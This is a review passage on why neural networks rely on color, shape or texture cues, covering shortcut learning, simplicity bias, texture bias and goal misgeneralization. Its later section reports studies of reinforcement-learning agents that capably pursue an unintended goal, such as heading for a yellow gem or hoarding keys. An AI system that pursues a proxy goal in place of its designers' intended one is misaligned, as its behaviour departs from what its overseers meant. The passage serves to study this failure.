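| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 95.1% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.7% | 55.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 94.7% | 21.7% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 91.7% | 32.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 93.0% | 44.6% |

These models mostly give the color shown in the image, even when that is the wrong answer. The larger versions of Qwen and PaliGemma made this mistake less often, but LLaVA-NeXT did much worse than the Qwen model of the same size.

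Lietzow and colleagues also found that the visible color reaches the answer by default, while the usual color gets there only through a few attention heads, the small units that move information around in a transformer. They identified the 2.5% to 4.8% of heads that mattered most, set their output to zero, and repeated both questions on pictures that a model had previously handled correctly. Between 68% and 96% of the answers about the usual color switched to the visible color, while at most 7.5% of the answers about the visible color changed.

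*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) seems to conflict with Lietzow's result. It tested models on counterintuitive images and found that most named object colors correctly only about 30% of the time. The paper suggests that expectations interfered or that models attached a color to the wrong object. Low accuracy isn't enough to establish the first explanation, because it doesn't show how often the wrong answer was the object's usual color. Lietzow's pictures also showed familiar single objects with a direct question, while a more complicated scene gives a model more chances to attach a color to the wrong object.

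In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026), simple classifiers could predict an object's usual color from the image encoder's output, before any language model was involved, even when the picture was gray or showed the object in another color. They could not recover the false color from a gray version of a recolored picture, so the information must come from recognizing the object and not from the brightness that remains when color is removed. The classifier may have learned to associate banana features with yellow, so the result doesn't show that the encoder itself represents a gray banana as yellow.

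The color a model gives for a familiar object also depends on how one asks. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026), models matched words to squares on a grid of colors, a task taken from a board game. They picked a suitable yellow for "banana" and orange for "pumpkin" but a blue square for "apple". They picked the same blue square for "axolotl" and "toad", so it seems more like a default answer than a color they associate with apples. Lietzow's models, which answered in words, gave the usual color more than 90% of the time when the picture didn't contradict it.

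Fewer studies have tested whether vision-language models correct for lighting. *When Lighting Deceives* (March 2025) described their robustness to natural changes in lighting as a critical gap in the research. In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 155 models on several kinds of constancy. The models averaged 58.8% on color constancy and 72.3% on shape constancy (recognizing, for example, that a plate seen at an angle is still round). Scores over the whole test ranged from below 20% for small models to above 90% for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old.

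Color constancy scores are hard to interpret when the test uses familiar scenes. A standard example is a white wall seen under different lights. A model could answer "white" because it has allowed for the light or because most walls are white. Testing it on a white banana in blue light would distinguish these explanations, as would testing it on any object without a usual color.

The best recent evidence avoids that problem but concerns gloss and metal instead of hue. In *AppCon-Bench*, Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026) rendered spheres and blobs in 135 materials and asked which of two objects had the same material as a third. The third object differed from the other two in either lighting or shape. Memory helps little here because a blob has no usual finish.

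| | Light changed | Shape changed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 77.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.9% | 74.1% |

Qwen3.8-27B, the best of 12 open models at this task, did slightly better than people when the light changed and clearly worse when the shape changed. The same pattern appeared in two harder versions of the task. LLaVA-1.6, a model from early 2024, scored 49.9% overall, no better than guessing. Given that much progress, the color results for older models may no longer hold, and a model that can match a glossy surface under two different lights may well be able to match a yellow one.

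## Why training settles on one cue rather than another

Flachot's networks had to use color because shape carried no information about the label. Most training sets don't require one particular cue. In the photographs of bananas and plums, color and shape each predict the label every time. Networks trained on such data still tend to use the same cue as one another, so something besides the labels must influence the choice.

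### Predictivity and availability

Predictivity is how reliably a cue indicates the label. If nine in ten yellow fruits are bananas and nine in ten purple ones are plums, color has a predictivity of 0.9. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the pixels. When a fruit fills the frame, its color is much more available than the shape of its stalk, even if the stalk's shape identifies the fruit perfectly.

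Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial data in which they could set the two properties separately. Each example has a label $y$, either +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, $z_c$ for a "core" cue and $z_s$ for a potential shortcut. Both numbers tend to be positive in one class and negative in the other, so the sign of each suggests a label. Predictivity is the probability that the suggestion is right:

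$$\rho_i = \Pr\big(y = \text{sign}(z_i)\big)$$

The network receives the two numbers only after the researchers have mixed them into an input $x$ with 100 values:

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random unit vectors, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how strongly each cue appears in the input. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut more available without making it more informative. Similarly, a bigger banana puts more yellow in a photograph but doesn't make yellow a better sign of a banana.

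Some use of the shortcut is reasonable, since it does carry information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data:

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

The reliance score measures how closely a model's answers follow one cue rather than the other across all combinations of the two, so it is more like a measure of cue preference than a removal test. It ranges from −1, when the answers follow only the core cue, to +1, when they follow only the shortcut.

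When both cues had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive, and one such network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. The bias grew with the number of layers and was relatively small in linear networks.

Hermann and colleagues also derived the trade-off mathematically for very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of unit that passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones. Such a network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product $\alpha_i\mu_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is the cue's amplification and $\mu_i$ is its average value in the positive class. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to $\mu = 1.28$ and one of 0.8 to $\mu = 0.84$, so the network favors the less predictive cue once that cue's amplification is more than about 1.5 times the other's ($1.28/0.84$).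 The derivation relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not its size. Some of the experiments used a ratio of 64, far above this threshold, so a network just past it might show hardly any bias.

In images, a cue's availability depends partly on its area. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colors both indicated the class. The network relied more on the larger object's color, even when that color predicted the class less reliably. They saw a similar effect in photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat fell much further than an optimal classifier's would have. Shrinking the background or removing its color restored some of the accuracy.

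The area a cue covers may also explain part of models' preference for texture in cue-conflict images, where the texture covers the background as well as the object. Hermann and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Alexa Tartaglini and others, who gradually faded the background texture and found that models classified increasingly by shape. Doshi found the same effect after masking the backgrounds.

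### Four cues, all equally good

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) made four cues equally predictive. They added color to small pictures of simple shapes on a black background. The training set was diagonal, like the fruit photographs, so each of three labels always came with its own color, size, shape and range of orientations. A network could reach 100% accuracy on this set using any one of the four cues. The researchers then tested the network on all the other combinations and measured how often its answers matched the label associated with each cue.

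A fully connected network, a small ResNet and a vision transformer all relied mainly on color, scoring near 100% against the color labels. The fully connected network and the transformer scored 33%, which is chance, against each of the other three cues. The ResNet also relied on scale, shape and orientation to a lesser extent, in that order. Changing the random starting weights made little difference. When color was removed from the cues, the networks relied mainly on scale instead. On photographs of faces, networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age, although none of the three fully explained their accuracy.

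Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's complexity by looking for the smallest version of the ResNet that could learn that cue's labels with less than 1% error on the training images.

| Cue | Order of preference | Parameters needed | Size of basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 1 | 1,200 | Largest |
| Scale | 2 | 4,600 | Third |
| Shape | 3 | 17,600 | Second |
| Orientation | 4 | More than 273,000 | Smallest |

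None of the networks tested could fully memorize the orientation labels, so the last figure is a lower bound. The basins come from a separate experiment on the weights.

Color ranked first with Scimeca's pictures, but networks trained on everyday photographs lost little from grayscale in the removal tests, probably because color, though easy to extract, predicts the label less well in those photographs. In Scimeca's pictures each label has one flat color, while cars and cats in ImageNet come in many colors, and the light varies too.

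### Are simple rules more common?

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order in which networks prefer cues by how many settings of a network's weights produce each rule. Many settings fit the training set perfectly, some by following color and others by following shape. If far more of them follow color, training from a random starting point is more likely to end at one that does.

The reason to expect such a difference comes from earlier work by Guillermo Valle-Pérez and others on networks with random weights. The probability that random weights produce a given function $f$ has an approximate upper limit:

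$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, and $a$ and $b$ do not depend on $f$. If $a$ is 1, ten extra bits lower the limit about a thousandfold. Complex functions must therefore be rare, though a simple one need not be common. Researchers call the resulting tendency to fit data with simple functions simplicity bias.

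Scimeca and colleagues took ResNets that already followed one cue, perturbed their weights and retrained them on the diagonal data. A network that followed color returned to color even after a large perturbation, while networks that followed other cues shifted toward color as the perturbation grew. The largest perturbation after which a network still returns to its cue is a rough measure of the size of that cue's basin, the region of weights from which training leads to reliance on that cue. Basin size mostly matches the ResNet's order of preference, except that shape has a larger basin than scale even though the ResNet preferred scale.

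The complexity estimates are weaker evidence than they look. The size of the smallest ResNet that can learn a cue is close to a measure of how easily a ResNet learns it, so the estimates would be expected to match which cues the ResNet relies on. The finding that two quite different architectures also relied on color is more informative.

### Changing which rules are common

If networks learn simple rules because most weight settings produce them, an architecture in which complex rules are more common should learn different rules. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Neural Redshift*. They first gave untrained networks random weights and measured how complex the resulting functions were, for instance by how much the outputs could be compressed. Networks with ReLUs almost always produced simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. Networks with other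 activation functions, such as sine waves, produced much more complex functions when the weights were large. Simplicity bias therefore comes from common design choices, and other designs lack it.

They then trained small networks on images of handwritten digits beside a band of color. The target was a number that rose with both the digit and the strength of the color, so either cue was enough. To control the preferred complexity, they multiplied the input to each activation function $\phi$ by a constant $\alpha$:

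$$x \leftarrow \phi\big(\alpha(Wx + b)\big)$$

Networks with adjustable complexity relied on the color when $\alpha$, a constant in the architecture, was small. Their accuracy on the digit was highest at intermediate values of $\alpha$ and fell again at larger ones. Which cue the networks learned from the same data thus depended on $\alpha$.

This supports Scimeca's mechanism, because changing which functions are common also changed which cue the networks used. But it counts against the claim that neural networks are inherently biased toward simple cues. The networks had only two layers, however, and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that researchers had mostly applied measures of simplicity bias to small models and inputs with few dimensions.

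In a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed how hard it is to stop a network from relying on an easy cue. They used an optimizer to design activation functions and trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, both of which indicated the label. A standard network used only the digit, so it did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. An activation function designed for the photographs made the network rely more on them, but with long enough training the network went back to relying mainly on the digit. On ordinary image classification, the designed functions barely improved on standard ones and often resembled them. Simplicity bias evidently suits ordinary images well, which may be why researchers settled on architectures that have it.

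### How one cue crowds out another

Learning one cue early can also slow the learning of others. With the usual loss function for two classes, the correction that an example makes to the weights is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the right label. At the start $p$ is about 0.5. Once the network has learned that yellow means banana, $p$ may be 0.99, and the correction is a fiftieth of what it was. The network now learns to use the banana's curve very slowly, although the curve is as predictive as before. Researchers call this effect gradient starvation, and Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues analyzed it mathematically in 2021.

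*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) uses gradient starvation to explain why networks trained on images of tissue, textiles and ground surfaces learned from a few low-frequency components (broad gradations of light and dark), even though the fine detail was more predictive. "Texture" in a cue-conflict score may therefore refer to fairly coarse patterns.

A network can retain traces of a cue that its answers don't depend on. In 2020 Harshay Shah and colleagues trained networks on digits joined to photographs of cars or trucks, and found that replacing the photograph did not change the answers. The same was true of larger networks, adversarially trained networks and combinations of several networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same task and reports that one can still recover the photographs' contribution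 from the network.

More training data can sometimes shift the choice. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. An ideal learner picks the rule with the lowest total cost in bits:

$$\text{cost} = L + N \cdot D$$

where $L$ is the length of the rule's description, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D$ is the number of bits wasted per example because the rule predicts imperfectly. Suppose a color rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per photograph, while a shape rule takes 2,000 bits and wastes 0.1. With 1,000 photographs color is cheaper, at 600 bits against 2,100. The costs are equal at 4,750 photographs, and beyond that shape is cheaper.

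In a diagonal dataset, neither rule needs extra bits to correct errors, so the shorter rule gives the shorter total description however large $N$ becomes. Adding more yellow bananas and purple plums does not change which rule is preferred, because the extra data has to include fruit that the shorter rule misclassifies.

Marty and colleagues also predict that too much data can do harm. With enough examples, an ideal learner will learn complicated but unreliable cues, such as a large set of watermarks that reveal where each image came from. They report that networks trained on colored, watermarked digits switched cues in the predicted order.

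### How often the texture matches the label

Park and colleagues varied predictivity directly, using the textures they laid over small photographs. They call it cue precision and define it as the probability $p$ that the texture matches the label. With $K$ classes, and mismatched textures spread evenly over the other classes, the texture $T$ gives this much information about the label $Y$:

$$I = \log_2 K - \left[\,p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{K-1}{1-p}\,\right]$$

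The first term is the uncertainty about the label before the network sees the texture, and the bracket is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

For ten classes and a match rate of 0.75, this comes to 3.32 − (0.31 + 1.29), or about 1.72 bits. A texture that matches the class three times in four therefore provides about half of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the class.

Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each of seven fixed image representations, ranging from raw pixels to CLIP's encoder, and then tested the classifiers on photographs with the wrong texture.

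| Match rate in training | Information (bits) | Correct on conflict images | Followed the texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (chance) | 0 | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 55.2% | 9.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 0.75 | 1.72 | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 1.00 | 3.32 | 11.4% | 85.5% |

The last step, from 0.75 to 1.00, adds slightly less information than all the earlier steps together, but it lowers accuracy almost three times as much. A quarter of the training images still contradict the texture rule at 0.75, but none do at 1.00, so the classifier can fit the training labels without learning anything else.

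In Park's experiments, degrading the training images did not help when texture still matched every label, and accuracy on conflict images was only 5.6%. Lu's blurred, low-contrast training images did raise shape bias, probably because they made texture less informative.

Early training at a low match rate helped networks on conflict images, but fine-tuning quickly removed most of the benefit. Park and colleagues also trained two CNNs from scratch, then fine-tuned them on images in which texture was a highly reliable shortcut. Before fine-tuning, networks trained at a match rate of 0.10 were right on 30.5% of conflict images, compared with 8.8% for those trained at 0.75. After one epoch of fine-tuning, a single pass through the data, the accuracy of the 0.10 networks had dropped to 4.7%, and the share of texture answers had risen from 6.8% to 82.7%. After 48 epochs, all the networks followed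 the texture on almost every conflict image.

A developer who fine-tunes a carefully trained model on a small, uniform dataset could therefore very quickly make it rely on the shortcut again. It is uncertain how quickly this would happen in practice, because Park's textures are artificial and real textures seldom correspond so closely to a label.

### The case for data

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether the texture preference of ImageNet networks comes from the networks or from their training. They first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting cues, labeled by shape for some networks and by texture for others. The best-controlled version used large letters made of small copies of another letter, so that "shape" and "texture" differed only in scale. Both networks learned to classify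 the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training time for the large letter. So CNNs can learn to classify by shape when the labels require it.

Researchers found that random cropping, a routine step in training, is one reason models favor texture over shape. Developers cut a random piece out of each photograph, covering 8% to 100% of its area, and enlarge it to full size. A crop of a cat's flank shows fur but not the cat's outline, so random cropping makes overall shape less predictive of the label. When the researchers cropped from the center of each image instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and three other CNNs also moved toward shape. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

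They then added further changes to the training images one at a time. Each row below includes all the changes above it.

| ResNet-50 training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Color distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
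| Crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Stronger changes | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Every row uses the same architecture, yet the network goes from mostly following texture to mostly following shape. Shape answers more than tripled, so the higher score doesn't come only from fewer texture answers. In Burgert's comparison of two ResNet-50s, the training recipe also changed cue reliance.

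Architecture had smaller effects. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with local self-attention barely changed shape bias, which was 20.2% with self-attention and 23.2% with convolution. This is fairly direct evidence that convolution is not the main cause of low shape bias, although each attention unit still covered only a small neighborhood.

### The case for architecture

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kayyam (2026) argues instead that texture bias is rooted in the architecture of CNNs and that more data or augmentation will not remove it. Small filters favor local patterns over long-range structure. Pooling, which merges the responses from neighboring positions, discards the exact spatial relations that define a global shape.

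The experiment behind the argument uses images 28 pixels wide. In training, every square has stripes and every circle has dots, so either cue is enough. Size and position vary at random. Kayyam trained each network from scratch on 5,000 images without augmentation, repeated this ten times, and tested under four conditions:

- the original pairing of shape and texture
- the reverse pairing, with dotted squares and striped circles
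- texture alone, spread over the whole image
- shape alone, with the texture neutralized

Kayyam tested a standard CNN, a vision transformer, a fully connected network and a "sparse" CNN that suppresses most of its activations. All were almost perfect on the original pairing of shape and texture. When the pairing was reversed, accuracy collapsed because the networks classified by texture. They were also more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict and removal tests agreed.

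The fully connected network is a serious problem for the conclusion. It has no small filters or pooling, and Kayyam notes that its reliance on texture, if any, must come from the data alone. If this network also follows texture, convolution isn't necessary for the effect. Kayyam argues that transformers keep some local bias because they divide images into patches, but a fully connected network has no patches. Convolution might still strengthen a preference that other networks have for different reasons. Showing this would require comparing how strongly each architecture follows texture over a range of stimuli.

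A simpler explanation is availability, or how easily a network can extract a cue. Shape and texture are both perfectly predictive in Kayyam's training set, but they occupy very different areas. A circle 10 pixels across differs from the square that encloses it only at the corners, by about 21 pixels in 100, while dots and stripes differ across the whole surface. The experiment may therefore show that these textures are easier than these shapes for almost any network to extract. Kayyam agrees that networks favor features that are easy to extract, and attributes their behavior to architecture, objective and optimization, which is a broader claim than one about convolution.

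The sparse CNN did better on the reversed pairing and on shape alone, so a structural change can shift cue reliance without new data. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) had already found that keeping only the strongest activations raises shape bias. But in Kayyam's tests the improvement did not extend to textured digits or clothing. The improvement also doesn't show that convolution caused the problem.

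Kayyam's prediction about data is harder to reconcile with the results of Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, or with the ResNet-50 that Lu's group brought to a 90% shape bias. Kayyam answers that augmentation changes a network's behavior but not the mechanism, so the bias returns when the data shift. Park's fine-tuning result fits that account, but it fits the data explanation equally well, because the new data made texture highly predictive again.

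Architecture clearly has some influence. Park and colleagues pretrained small networks on digits whose texture always matched the label. After fine-tuning, a CNN classified 3.2% of conflict images correctly, compared with 48.0% for a small attention network. In their simpler task with four shapes and four textures, however, a CNN and a small transformer did about equally badly, at 5.6% and 3.8%. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith also found some support for the point about pooling. A simple classifier could recover an object's shape from ResNet-50's last convolutional layer 66% of the time, but less often after the pooling step.

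There is better support for a narrower version of Kayyam's claim, that standard CNNs are poor at using the overall arrangement of parts. Doshi's anagrams provide some evidence for this, since the usual methods of raising shape bias barely improved the scores. Even on these images, changing the training had a larger effect than changing the architecture. A transformer trained on ImageNet labels did only slightly better than a ResNet-50, while one of the same size trained on captions did far better than either.

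## The intended cue, and agents that learned color when shape was meant

Much of the work on cue preference treats shape as the intended cue, meaning the one the designer wants the model to rely on when cues disagree. But for some tasks the intended cue is color or texture.

### Ripeness, fabric and a shoe-shaped cake

Suppose a developer wants to sort bananas by ripeness. In the training photographs, the ripe bananas are yellow and also more curved, because they came from a different grower. The developer would want a straight yellow banana classified as ripe, so color is the intended cue and shape is the shortcut. The intended cue is the color of the peel rather than of the pixels, since an unripe banana under a yellow lamp is still unripe. If a grower adds a variety that stays green when ripe, color would no longer give the answer the developer wants. A cue can be the intended one over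 a limited range of cases, where it stands in for the property the developer cares about.

Fabric is a similar case. If all the corduroy in the training set is trousers and all the denim is jackets, a corduroy jacket separates texture from shape. For a designer who wants to know the fabric, the correct answer is "corduroy". A strong preference for shape would be a fault in this model, because it would lead the model to answer "denim".

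The intended cue depends on what the designer would endorse if asked, so a picture can have one even if the designer never considered it. Someone who trains a cow detector on photographs of pastures may not have thought about beaches, but would agree at once that a cow on a beach is a cow. A cake baked in the shape of a shoe is harder. The developer of a photo-search program might want "cake", "shoe" or both, or might have no opinion even after thinking about it. If the developer has no opinion, the picture has no intended cue, and neither answer is an error until somebody decides. The cat with elephant skin is arguably another example, since few designers need a classifier for such pictures.

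Researchers rarely state which standard they use. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how 287 papers explain what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics, "spurious" means that the correlation is not causal, but only 12 of the papers relied on causality. Of the rest, 126 judged a correlation by whether it holds on new data, 104 by its relevance to the task, 80 by whether it causes harm, and 53 by whether a person would use it. Some papers used several standards.

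The standards can conflict. For example, the brightness of the night predicts the tides because the moon affects both. The correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable and useful for forecasting. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what the developer or user wants and is rarely a property of the data. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though people often have clear expectations.

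### Why shape is the usual standard

The case for shape as the intended cue for everyday objects rests on how people name them. Adults overwhelmingly follow shape in conflict images, and young children do much the same when they learn words. In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed children an unfamiliar object, gave it a made-up name such as "dax", and asked which other objects were also a dax. The other objects matched the first in shape, material or size. By about age two, children consistently extended the name to objects of the same shape. They chose by shape less consistently when the experimenters gave no name and asked only which objects were alike.

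Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues review three decades of research on this effect in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*. Psychologists also call it the shape bias, but they mean a child's choice among objects, not the ratio that researchers compute for networks. The size of a child's vocabulary predicts the bias better than age does, and teaching it to children early makes them learn nouns faster outside the laboratory. If people name most solid objects by shape, a designer who labels photographs with those names will usually count the answer based on shape as correct.

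But the same research shows that children don't always follow shape. English-speaking three-year-olds who see an object with eyes, which suggests an animal, extend its name only to objects that match it in several properties, including shape and texture. A phrase such as "some dax" directs their attention to material when the thing is nonsolid. Sixteen-month-olds attended more to material when they sat in a highchair, where they usually eat, than when they sat at an ordinary table. Kucker and colleagues conclude that the shape bias mainly concerns a child's first guess about a new category. Around their first birthday, before the bias is established, children rely heavily on parts such as a duck's bill or a car's wheels, which are closer to local than to global shape.

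Psychologists also disagree about where the shape bias comes from. Kucker and colleagues attribute it to learned regularities in language and the visual world. *How specific is the shape bias* reports that three-year-olds also chose by shape when they were asked for an object of the same kind and given no new name. It argues that children treat shape as a sign of an object's kind. *The shape of thought* defends a similar view. On either account, shape is evidence about an object's category, and other evidence could sometimes be better.

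Matching people may also be the wrong aim. Bell and Wang point out that most psychological research draws on participants from Western, educated and wealthy societies, and that some findings about visual perception differ substantially elsewhere. Developers of medical systems often want to do better than people, and Geirhos and colleagues accept this point for medical and safety-critical uses. Shape is therefore a reasonable default for naming everyday objects, but a designer with another purpose can choose a different cue.

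### The yellow gem and the red line

The same question arises in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent takes actions in an environment and is trained to collect more of a numerical reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in computer-generated mazes. The agent received only pixels as input, and could identify the goal by either its color or its shape, but not by its position.

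The researchers then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line. In a sample of 102, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time, not counting cases in which it had to cross the red line to get there. The agent did well if the designer meant "yellow things", but if the designer meant "lines", it navigated skillfully to the wrong object.

That second reading is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent earns low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal from the intended one. An agent that got stuck in a corner would also earn little reward, but because it lacked capability, so researchers have to check how the agent behaves as well as how much reward it earns. In a game where opening chests earns the reward and keys are useful only for opening them, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) counts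 the keys an agent carries. The test levels have at most three reachable chests, so an agent with more than three keys is probably collecting keys for their own sake.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test. Let $\tau$ be the agent's path, $R$ a possible goal and $d$ a fixed pattern of behavior with no goal. They compare

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

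where $\eta$ is the prior weight of each goal or pattern. Goal misgeneralization means that the reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average the larger of the two, so that pursuit of some goal explains the path better. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a program heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that had memorized a route and got lost. The sums quickly become impossible to compute in larger environments.

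### A thousand agents in a simpler maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the maze experiment. The program shrinks each image from 512 to 64 pixels on a side before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 mazes, this made the line vanish about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. When visible, each object covered one to four pixels. The agent may therefore sometimes go to the gem because it can't see the line, rather than because it prefers color to shape.

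They built a simpler version to remove the problem. Every maze was 5 by 5 with no dead ends, both objects were visible, and the colors were pure. Training took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and run over 10 million test episodes. Most setups used 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training mazes. They then tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes.

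A capable agent may step on one object by accident on its way to the other. To measure how often this happens, the researchers put an invisible object in the maze with a yellow line, and an agent stepped on it about 20% of the time. They therefore counted choosing an object in 80% of the mazes as a full preference. They measured capability by episode length. A trained agent needed about 4 steps on average to reach an object, while a random agent needed 96.

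The first 100 agents trained on a yellow line against textured backgrounds. When choosing between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. When the line was blue, some agents lost much of their ability to reach either object.

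Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute these differences to the way a computer stores color, as separate red, green and blue channels. The differences would be hard to explain if agents followed either "yellow" or "line" as a person understands them.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
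| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |

An agent can detect a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and training does not favor any of these. An agent that uses only the green channel gets no signal from a red line on a black background, so it goes to the gem. Similarly, an agent that uses only the red channel goes to the gem when the other object is a green line.

The account is less complete when both objects are visible in the channel an agent uses. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so brightness there can't explain why an agent prefers the line. Agents may choose by shape in such cases, which would mean they had learned something about both cues.

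The researchers trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, and these agents' results with red lines and with green lines were much more alike. This suggests that the textures, whose colors are unevenly spread over the channels, caused part of the earlier difference. When given a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. The researchers then tested whether an agent's preference for green over red predicted its preference for the yellow gem over the red line, as the channel explanation implies. The regression accounted for 56% of the variation among agents ($R^2 = 0.56$), which was less than the researchers had expected.

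One agent fits the explanation badly. It preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, perhaps because it had learned shape and gave color less weight. A group of 100 agents trained on a red line is a bigger problem for the explanation. Red occupies a single channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected these agents to keep following lines. When tested with a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split about evenly between the two, and the researchers could not explain why.

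They also trained 512 agents on a white line, which is visible in all three color channels, and tested each with 11 pairs of objects. Only one capable agent strongly followed the training color, preferring a white gem to a yellow line. Another agent did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. If they had tested only a handful of agents, they would probably have missed both.

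### Shape wins in a newer maze

In a more recent follow-up, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects that combined one of three colors with one of four shapes, then let them choose between pairs of objects. In contrast to the earlier result, shape usually had more influence than color among agents with a single training goal, though this depended on the particular color and shape. An agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red objects.

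Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is roughly the value of its color plus the value of its shape. Training raises both until the goal's total value reaches a target $T$. Leaving out interactions between features, each feature $f$ of the goal gains

$$\Delta v_f = \frac{s_f}{s_{\text{color}} + s_{\text{shape}}}\,(T - v)$$

where $v$ is the goal's value before training and $s_f$ is the feature's salience, or how strongly it drives learning. The fitted saliences are about 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for a diamond. With a target of 10, training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 6.6 and "red" 3.4. Training on a red diamond gives "diamond" 4.4 and "red" 5.6.

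The order of training matters too. If the agent trained on red diamonds moves on to red crosses, the new goal already has a value of 5.6 because it is red. Only 4.4 remains to be gained, so "cross" ends at 2.9 instead of 6.6. The agents behaved in much the same way. A feature shared by both goals grew stronger and limited learning of the new feature, which resembles gradient starvation.

The experiments used one type of network and one seed per agent. Seeds mattered a lot in the simpler maze, so the result for any single agent is weak evidence, but the average over many goals is stronger. Together, the maze studies don't support a general rule that agents prefer color, even though color is often easy for networks to learn.

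### Many models behind one score

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the variation between seeds to underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on test data from the training distribution. An arbitrary choice such as the seed can then affect which of these models a developer gets.

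They trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet with different seeds and tested them on ordinary photographs, digitally altered ones, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across networks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
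| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

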